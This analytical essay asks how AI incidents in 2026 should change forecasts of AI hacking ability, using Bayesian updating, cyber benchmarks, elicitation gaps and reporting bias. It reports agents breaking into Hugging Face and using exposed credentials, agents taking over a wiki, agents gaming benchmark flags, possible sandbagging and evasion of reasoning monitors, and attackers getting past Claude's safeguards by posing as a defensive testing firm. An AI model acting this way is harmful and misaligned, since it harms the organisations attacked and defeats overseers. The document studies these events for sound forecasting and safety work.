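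A second incident requires similar care. Turing's man who died in bed also had a father who died of heart failure and a bedroom on the ground floor. These three facts have ratios of 8/3, 12/5 and 10, which multiply to 64 and turn prior odds of 1 to 4 into 16 to 1. But Turing allows this multiplication only if the facts are independent, both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. If people often move their beds downstairs because they are too ill to climb, and ill people tend to die in bed, then the ground-floor bedroom and the death in bed are partly the same evidence.

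The general rule for two incidents is

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first

Suppose the same company's agents commit a second break-in soon after the first, through the same gap in the company's monitoring. Assume that, given the first incident, the second has probability 0.6 if models can break into defended companies unaided and 0.4 if they cannot. The second figure is high because something else, such as very weak defences, must then explain the first incident and could easily produce another. The second incident's ratio is therefore 1.5, and the doubtful forecaster should go from 90% to about 93%. Multiplying the odds by 20 again would have given 99.4%.

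Many of the incidents of 2026 seem to share causes. OpenAI disclosed that during the Hugging Face attack its agents had also used exposed passwords or keys for four accounts on four other services. According to Astral Codex Ten, this led to claims that OpenAI had hacked four companies. For a capability forecast, the attack and the use of these accounts are parts of one event. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics of the industry blame many of the year's incidents on companies' security lapses. If they are right, a run of incidents is partly evidence of one repeated bad practice.

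Publicity can also cause several reports to appear together. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) says other AI companies "jumped on the bandwagon" with worrying events of their own after OpenAI's disclosure. A cluster of reports in one autumn may therefore reflect a change in what companies were willing to publish.

Forecasting methods can also lack independence. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Daniel Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because three ways of forecasting the automation of programming "independently" gave basically the same date. But all three methods feed into the same model of AI progress, and Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to each. The forecasters say they may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views. The methods' agreement is some evidence for the date, but weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups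 would be.

### Updating when nothing happens

If an incident would raise a forecaster's probability, its absence has to lower it. This follows from the fact that a prior is an average of the possible posteriors:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

If the first posterior is above the prior, the second must be below it. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in the LessWrong essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which adds that the rule covers size as well as direction, so a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

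In the worked example, the probability of no incident is 0.90 if models have the ability and 0.995 if they lack it. The likelihood ratio for a period with no incident is therefore about 0.905.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After an incident | After no incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can break in (confident forecaster) | 90% | 99.4% | 89.1% |
| Models can break in (doubtful forecaster) | 30% | 90% | 27.9% |
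| Progress is faster than trend | 30% | 39% | 29.1% |

For the doubtful forecaster, the overall chance of an incident is only 3.35%. The small chance of gaining 60 points and the very large chance of losing 2 balance exactly when each change is weighted by its probability. A forecaster who sharply raises their estimate after an incident but never lowers it in quiet months will become more and more certain over time, whatever the truth is. How much a quiet period should lower the estimate depends on how many opportunities for an incident it contained.

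Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* gives a similar example with made-up numbers. Someone considers two theories equally likely, one putting the chance that a laboratory leak causes a pandemic at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. Their overall estimate is about 21% per decade. It rises to 27.5% if they learn that Covid came from a laboratory and falls to 20% if they learn that it did not. The essay concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too, so whether Covid came from a laboratory matters less than people think. The size of the update also depends on the question. Learning that Covid came from a laboratory would only slightly change an estimate of how often such leaks happen, but it would settle whether a leak can cause a pandemic.

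People break the rule when they read every outcome as support for the same belief. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites a 1631 account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. The accusers he described took a woman's fear as proof of guilt, and took calm as proof too, because they believed witches pretend to be innocent. A forecaster would make the same mistake by treating every break-in as proof that AI agents are dangerous and every month without one as proof that they are hiding what they can do.

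The rule also limits how far people can expect to change their minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies it to AI catastrophe. Someone who now gives catastrophe a 1% probability should see a less than 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and a less than 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Otherwise their expected future estimate would be above 1%, and they should raise their present one. The same applies to people who say they will take AI hacking seriously once it hits a real company. If they are nearly sure it will, they should already hold most of the belief they expect to have afterwards.

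People can still sometimes guess the direction of their next update. The doubtful forecaster above is 97% sure that their estimate will fall slightly. Carlsmith likewise thinks that people with some reasonable views of AI risk should expect to become more worried over time.

Forecasters can use the rule to decide which news to ignore. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had affected the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, one of the forecasters replied that it probably hadn't, because their forecasting model already accounts for a stronger system every few months. By the same reasoning, a long gap without a stronger system should push their dates later.

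### Invented numbers

One objection is that nobody knows how likely a public break-in would be if models could carry one out, or if they couldn't. Figures like 0.10 and 0.005 are guesses, and putting them into a formula may only make them look scientific.

Turing had the same difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, three messages in an unfamiliar cipher each have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th. Turing put the prior probability that this is a fixed rule at about 1 in 5,000,000, partly by multiplying in a figure of 1 in 500 that was "a complete guess". If there is no rule, the chance of this match in all three messages is 1 in 676³, or about 1 in 309 million. The posterior odds are therefore about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. If the guess were ten times too high, the odds would still be about 6 to 1.

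The way to handle a guessed number is to vary it and see which conclusions still hold. Knowing roughly how high or low a ratio could be is often enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes using upper and lower bounds in this way. In the break-in example, the least certain figure is 0.005, the chance of an apparent incident if models lack the ability. The next table varies it and keeps the other figure at 0.10.

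| Chance of an apparent incident if models lack the ability | Ratio | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 36% | 68% | 97.8% |
| 0.005 | 20 | 69% | 90% | 99.4% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 92% | 98% | 99.9% |

In every row, the confident forecaster ends up nearly certain, and the one who started at 30% ends up thinking the ability is more likely than not. But someone who started at 10% could end anywhere from 36% to 92%, so they should check what else could have produced such a report before trusting the calculation. For the Hugging Face break-in, there is fairly good evidence against both a hidden human attacker and an invented story.

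The conclusion about speed is more robust than one might expect. To go from 30% to 90% on faster-than-trend progress, a forecaster needs a likelihood ratio of 21, meaning that the incident was 21 times as probable under fast progress as under ordinary progress. If its probability under ordinary progress was 0.08, the ratio cannot exceed 12.5, because its probability under fast progress cannot exceed 1. Even that implausible maximum would raise the forecast only to 84%. Ratios between 1 and 3 seem more realistic, and they leave the forecaster between 30% and 56%. Someone could get a much larger update by claiming that ordinary progress made a break-in extremely unlikely in 2026, but they would have to explain why tests already suggested one was coming.

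The final percentages deserve little trust, and nobody should report 99.4% as a finding. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree have to say whether they disagree about the prior, how often a capable model would cause an incident, or how easily a false account could arise.

### Hypotheses that nobody listed

A harder problem is that the rule only divides belief among the hypotheses a forecaster has thought of. Turing called his cipher argument "to some extent fallacious" because it assumed that V and G either always appeared in those places or appeared there by chance. The pattern might hold only on that day, for instance, or VG might stand for a common pair of letters such as TH. Turing said one always had to remember that there might be "other theories not yet suggested".

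Before the July break-in, forecasters asking whether a model could break into a company would probably have pictured one agent working alone. Those who had never considered that a large group of agents might cooperate to do it had no probability to update.

Another illustrative calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let E now be the whole pattern of events in July, including the cooperation. Suppose it has probability 0.001 if a single model can break in alone and 0.00005 if it cannot. The ratio is still 20, so the doubtful forecaster would still go from 30% to 90%. But the pattern is very improbable under both hypotheses. Now add a third hypothesis, that large groups of agents can do things no single agent can, with a prior of only 1% and a probability of 0.1 of producing this pattern. Its posterior is about 75%, so most of the 90% that the forecaster had given to the single capable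 model should have gone to a hypothesis the forecaster had not included.

A real surprise can therefore justify a much larger revision than the original calculation allowed. Astral Codex Ten, which generally argues for small updates, makes an exception for events that reveal a deeper flaw in someone's model. Its example is a terrorist attack that turns out to be the work of the Illuminati, who have just switched from manipulating financial markets to terrorism. Past attack rates would then be a poor guide because they predate the switch.

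Researchers disagree about whether a forecaster should prepare for this by reserving some probability for "something else". *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines several theories to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, leaves out this catch-all on the grounds that nobody knows its prior or what it predicts. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) includes unknown physics theories. For each observation that its main theories could explain, it adds the hypothesis that some other viable theory explains that observation. The second approach suits incidents better, because leaving out the catch-all amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. A forecaster can also often say which part of an event an unknown explanation would have to cover, such as how the attackers found their way in, even without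 knowing what the explanation is.

Less guidance is available on what to do once a new hypothesis has arrived. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019) extends Bayes' rule to people who learn of new possibilities and receive evidence at the same time, like a patient whose doctor explains that a disease comes in two variants. The extended rule matches the ordinary one when no new possibilities have been discovered. When some have, it restricts their probabilities only as far as ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires, so the forecaster still has to judge how plausible the new hypothesis is.

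That judgement is open to abuse, because after an event anyone can invent a hypothesis that fits it perfectly. "Agents were certain to attack Hugging Face that weekend" gives the break-in a probability of 1 but deserves almost no belief. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes penalising complexity by giving each hypothesis H a prior of 2 to the power of −K(H), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses H. Every extra bit halves the prior, so each detail of the data copied into a hypothesis lowers its prior. No general method can calculate K(H), so forecasters can only follow the principle that a new explanation should be simple and should apply to more than the case that inspired it.

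The idea about groups of agents does fairly well by that standard. It is short, and it applies beyond the break-in, since it also predicts that groups will beat single agents on ordinary tests when both have the same total computing power. If they do, the larger revision was justified; otherwise, the forecaster should reverse most of it.

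## What tests had already shown, and where they understate ability

On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter that people should mostly have seen the attack coming. The attack used at least three zero-days in the two companies' systems, and Epoch thought the exact details would have been hard to predict. But based on several independent tests, Epoch already expected that the best models could carry out an attack of this kind with their safeguards off.

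### The tests behind Epoch's argument

Epoch named five tests. FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench come from Irregular, a company that measures AI models' hacking ability. The simulated networks, or cyber ranges, come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Test | What the model has to do | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack | Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks |
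| ExploitBench | Do the same with 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Mythos built one attack that was more reliable than the best human attempts |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Take over a simulated company network | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took full control |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a long attack with many stages | Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs |
| FrontierCyber | Break into current software and devices that contain no planted flaw | GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days |

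AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April, and Epoch published its own analysis of hacking ability on 11 June, both before the attack. The timing matters because it is easy to connect evidence to an event once the event has happened. Like the attack, many of the tests required a model to chain several weaknesses together.

Even the agents' behavior had a small precedent. AISI had accidentally given a model an impossible hacking task, and the model tried to get into the systems running the test, which set off a security alert.

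The earlier tests did not fully match the incident. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that outsiders had not tested. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and none of the results Epoch cited came from hundreds of agents working together.

Someone who knew these results in June could reasonably have been about 90% sure that AI agents could break into a technology company, but had much less reason to be sure about a well-defended one.

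### Claude Mythos Preview and the debate over hype

Much of this evidence was only three months old. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could secure their software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

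Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single score per model, the Cyber Epoch Capabilities Index. It then fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025 and calculated how many months ahead of that trend each model was.

Some ExploitGym tasks are unsolvable, so Epoch assumed that 65% of the total were solvable, which raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 27%. Assuming any share of 50% or more gave similar results.

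Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is ahead of the trend, so the jump was very probably real, but its size is uncertain. Much of the gain came from four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges, and an Anthropic benchmark in which models attack programs that hold money on the Ethereum blockchain.

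The sceptics likened Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5 because some early tests used an unfinished version that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the first tests were also saturated, meaning models already scored close to the maximum, so the tests could not have shown a large difference.

All of this concerns exploiting flaws, or turning known weaknesses into attacks. An attacker also has to find a weakness, and Epoch was unsure how much Mythos Preview had helped with that. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the increase, but so could the large amount of extra searching that Glasswing paid for. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

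A startup called AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several other AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better. Epoch took this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. But curl may also have had few flaws left to find, in which case testing on it could not distinguish a good tool from an excellent one.

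Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview on par with elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which ones mattered. These can save a security team a lot of time, but they are less dramatic than its improvement at building attacks.

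Some commentators were premature in thinking, by late June, that the argument had become irrelevant. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, pointed to the progress of open-weight models. But in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best such model, GLM-5.2, performed like Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier that came before the jump. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

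### Simulated networks and the trend to December 2026

An AISI cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model must work through step by step. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a site with industrial equipment.

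AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, followed in December. It took five months to build, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately built-in route for attackers. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took it over in every run they completed.

| Model | Range | Full takeovers |
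|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

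Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6 Astra's typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models got full marks, so progress between them is visible only in speed and cost.

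To track the pace of improvement, AISI measures time horizons on a separate set of smaller tasks, at 80% success instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Leaving out any one model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

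Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. At the time, AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

Later results make it less likely that the incident was a one-off. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyScenarioBench, its success rate was 59%, up from 27%.

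Neither model solved any challenge in FrontierCyber's top category, "Elite". That does not show how close the models are to solving those challenges, because the categories reflect predicted difficulty and the predictions were not very accurate. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives Astra the company's highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", partly because the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". These findings can both be true, since the tests used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so a forecast about "hardened systems" needs to name the systems.

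### The elicitation gap

The evidence so far suggests that a forecaster who follows the tests should learn little about capability from an incident, unless the tests understated what the models could do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a test and what it can do with a better set-up, more time or more computing power.

Tests can understate ability by limiting a model's computing budget, and this effect is the easiest to measure. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model can use on each task. When the safety group Lyptus Research raised the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million tokens to 10 million, the model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

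Lyptus estimates that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a gain of that size equals about ten months of progress. If this model had completed a ten-hour job in a real incident, a forecaster who knew only the lower figure might have concluded that AI was ten months ahead of schedule. But that figure was low because the testers had stopped the model early.

Extra time does not always help so much. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break encryption algorithms, with a standard limit of two hours per task. It also retested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with a limit of sixteen hours.

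| Model | What the test measured | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Time horizon on hacking tasks | 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | 10.5 hours (10 million tokens) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Encryption algorithms broken | 61 (2 hours) | 75 (16 hours) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Programs understood without their source code | 88.0% (one attempt) | 99.2% (four attempts) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Programs understood without their source code | 55.9% (one attempt) | 68.7% (four attempts) |

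Mythos 5 broke 23% more algorithms when given eight times as long. The benchmark's creators found that the extra hours mostly helped it build and run attacks, and did little to help it devise them. One attack on the encryption scheme SIKE took 8.9 hours to finish, using a method mathematicians had already published. Many of the remaining tasks would need more computing than anyone could practically supply, and some have no workable attack.

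The last two rows, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, concern repeated attempts. Benchmarks often score a single attempt, but a real attacker can usually try again. A model that takes over a network in 3 runs out of 10 would succeed at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time, if the runs are independent. The 97% figure is the better guide to whether AI can do this at all, while the 30% figure is the better guide to whether one agent can be relied on to do it.

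AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its time-horizon tests and knows that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. It also finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so the gap between measured and actual ability is growing. A test that keeps the same limit will therefore understate the pace of progress as well as current ability.

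Tests also understate ability when the set-up is weak, and AISI deliberately uses a simple version of the software that turns a model into an agent. It made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models it tested, and it thinks their scores are slightly too low as a result.

Safety measures can also make tests understate ability. AISI used to give agents internet access in some hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how it tightened this access after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. That was sensible, but it could make future scores a little less representative of what an attacker could do.

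Testing agents one at a time also misses what they can do together, because even if a test is repeated ten times, no agent can use what another has learned. Only a test that let agents cooperate could have shown what the Hugging Face agents gained by sharing their discoveries.

Refusals can hide a model's ability completely. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI and OpenAI switched off safeguards when they tested Astra's hacking ability, since otherwise the stronger model might have looked weaker. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, AISI only had to ask a few more times.

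A model might also underperform on purpose, for example because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. This part of the gap is the hardest to measure, because a model that is holding back can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability. Testers can look for signs in the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked it to evade monitoring. An incident could expose hidden ability if the model had a reason to use it. The Hugging Face break-in is not an example, since those agents were trying to make their scores look better.

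Finally, a saturated test can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test's hardest tasks. Only six of AISI's time-horizon tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. Its results would be the same whether its true horizon was 15 hours or 100. In June, Epoch could find no unsaturated benchmark that measured how well AI finds flaws in source code, so forecasters had to rely on less systematic evidence for one of the abilities that mattered most in July.

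### When tests overstate ability

Tests can also make models look more capable than they are. AISI's ranges have mostly lacked the things that stop real attackers, such as security staff, software that detects intruders and any penalty for setting off an alarm. In The Last Ones, the model also starts with access to the network. In April AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

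Zero Energy removed only some of these advantages. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Two models got perfect scores, which suggests that they had ability to spare, but it is unclear how much of it they would need against people trying to stop them. On Irregular's separate set of evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so Astra's progress in breaking into systems did not carry over to evasion.

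Leaked answers also inflate scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses flaws that are already public, so a model may have read about them in training. OpenAI was concerned about leaks, so it built a similar test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that test.

Leaks may not explain the whole drop. ExploitBench used flaws known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code. OpenAI describes the flaws in its newer test only as high-severity, so some may be harder or even impossible to exploit. During the newer test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorised.

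GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than Astra on the newer flaws, and the gap between them was wider than on the original test. So the original test probably overstated both models' ability and understated the improvement from Sol to Astra. Correcting for leaks should therefore lower estimates of present ability but perhaps raise estimates of the pace of improvement.

Scoring can go wrong without any leak. CyberGym, another benchmark in Epoch's index, asks models to crash a program using one particular flaw. Epoch thinks the instructions don't make this restriction clear enough, so a model can lose marks for a successful attack through a different flaw. Scores can also overstate ability, as when OpenAI's agents obtained ExploitGym flags in July without solving the tasks.

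A high score may also not translate into real-world results. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attackers were using familiar weaknesses, and the agency thought their AI tools gave them no new abilities.

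This is only weak evidence that the tests overstate ability, because the attackers were often using cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access, while the highest-scoring models come from developers that restrict their use for hacking. It does count against forecasts that infer a wave of sophisticated attacks directly from a benchmark score.

There is also direct evidence that skills from simulated networks can carry over to real ones. AISI had models look for weaknesses in a real cloud computing system, and one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The attack had five steps and cost less than £150 to find. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

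### Where an incident should count most

An incident should change a capability forecast most when the ability involved was untested, when models already scored near the maximum on the tests, or when the tests did too little to draw the ability out. If good tests already covered the ability, the incident mostly confirms their results. This rule works best applied to each part of an incident separately, because tests may have covered some parts well and others hardly at all.

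For the Hugging Face break-in, someone who already knew the tests might have sorted the evidence like this:

| What the agents did | What tests had covered by July | Size of update |
|---|---|---|
| Turned flaws into working attacks | Several benchmarks with room left at the top | Very small |
| Found zero-days | FrontierCyber, but no unsaturated benchmark for source code | Small |
| Moved through a company's network and took control | Simulated networks without defenders | Moderate |
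| Cooperated in a group of hundreds | None of the tests Epoch cited | Large |

The third row is moderate because the agents succeeded on live systems, and the simulations could not establish that they would. It isn't large because they had a whole weekend.

By contrast, under this rule most of the other cases that summer should hardly change an estimate of what AI can do. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin. Tests had shown for some time that models could do much harder things. These cases may still be important evidence about propensity and about how companies run their tests.

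When an incident exposes an elicitation gap, tests probably understated the ability of last year's models too. The forecaster should therefore raise their estimate of current ability much more than their estimate of the pace of progress. The estimate of pace should change more if the gap has been widening, as AISI's finding about recent models and larger budgets suggests.

What counts as untested also changes quickly. In June, a break-in at a company with strong security controls would have been well beyond anything AISI had tested. After the Zero Energy results in December, the same break-in should change a forecast much less, at least if nobody at the company was watching for intruders. An agent that stayed hidden from an active security team for several weeks would still justify a large update.

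## Which incidents become public, and how accurate first reports are

Publicly known AI incidents are a biased sample of all incidents. Before forecasters can update on an event, someone has to notice it, trace it to an AI system and disclose it, and reporters usually have to cover it. Some kinds of event are more likely than others to get through each of these steps, which creates a selection effect. For example, an agent that stayed hidden for weeks would probably never make the news.

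### Four filters

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began using DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the agents made roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The incident became public in September, when outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

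An incident can become public only if someone notices it, and noisy or destructive events are easier to notice. Even 17,000 posts on a nearly dead website attracted no public attention for over three months, and an intruder who copies some files and changes nothing leaves far less to find. A company that reads its agents' logs will also find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't, and will look worse as a result. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI published four cases in October that had all happened in June, and that it had not known about three of them until August or September.

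The next step is to trace the event to an AI. This is easiest when the AI runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can search the records. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no one else has such records. Public information about the misuse of commercial models is therefore more complete than information about the misuse of open ones. Tracing can be slow even for the developer, as it was for OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

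Someone then has to disclose the incident. OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it, and later explained that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). If other companies reason the same way, the record will contain the first event of each kind but leave out many of the repeats. Those omissions matter little for showing that something can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires the repeats. Attackers have no reason to disclose their successes.

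The press favours dramatic and novel incidents, and its coverage can also make a source look more authoritative than it is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The blog of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, called fraud using deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale that ended "study finds", although the source was an informal blog post.

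Together, the filters can have a large effect. The next table illustrates this with invented probabilities for two kinds of AI attack. Each is the probability that an event passes that filter, given that it has passed the ones above.

| Filter | Noisy attack | Quiet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices it | 90% | 20% |
| Someone traces it to an AI | 80% | 50% |
| Someone discloses it | 50% | 30% |
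| The press reports it | 90% | 50% |
| It passes all four | 32% | 1.5% |

If the two kinds of attack were equally common, about 96% of those in the news would be noisy. People who followed the news would overestimate how much damage a typical AI attack does. They might also underestimate how skilled AI attackers can be, since the ones who avoid detection would rarely make the news.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

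In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work.

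The attackers had built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. After a human entered a target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote attacks, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by its value to a spy. Humans decided when to move from exploring to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

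Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed work done with other tools.

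The 80–90% figure is less exact than it looks, partly because it is unclear what it is a percentage of. In the full report it refers to "tactical operations", but the same report puts the human share at 10–20% of "total effort", and in Anthropic's summary post the AI performs 80–90% of "the campaign". Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the attack software was the hardest part and that humans did it. If the percentage excludes that work, the AI's share of the whole project was smaller. Klein also estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. This estimate may be more useful to forecasters because it describes how much the AI helped rather than its share of the work.

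Other details in early reports were also wrong. The summary post first gave the attack speed as "thousands of requests per second". The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, so the original figure was hundreds of times too high. CyberScoop began its article by saying that hackers had used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations", but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few breaches.

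Security researchers complained mainly that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. BleepingComputer reported that Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic did not answer the site's requests for technical information. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders did not know how often humans had stepped in or which tasks AI had really speeded up. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others.

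Some outsiders could check the account because information was shared with them privately, but the public can't tell whether they did or what they found. This weakens the details more than the central claim. Anthropic concedes Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques, having written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. That is a good reason not to treat the campaign as evidence that AI could invent new attacks in 2025, but the claim that AI could carry out most steps of an intrusion with ordinary tools still seems fairly well supported. The 80–90% figure should count only as the company's own estimate.

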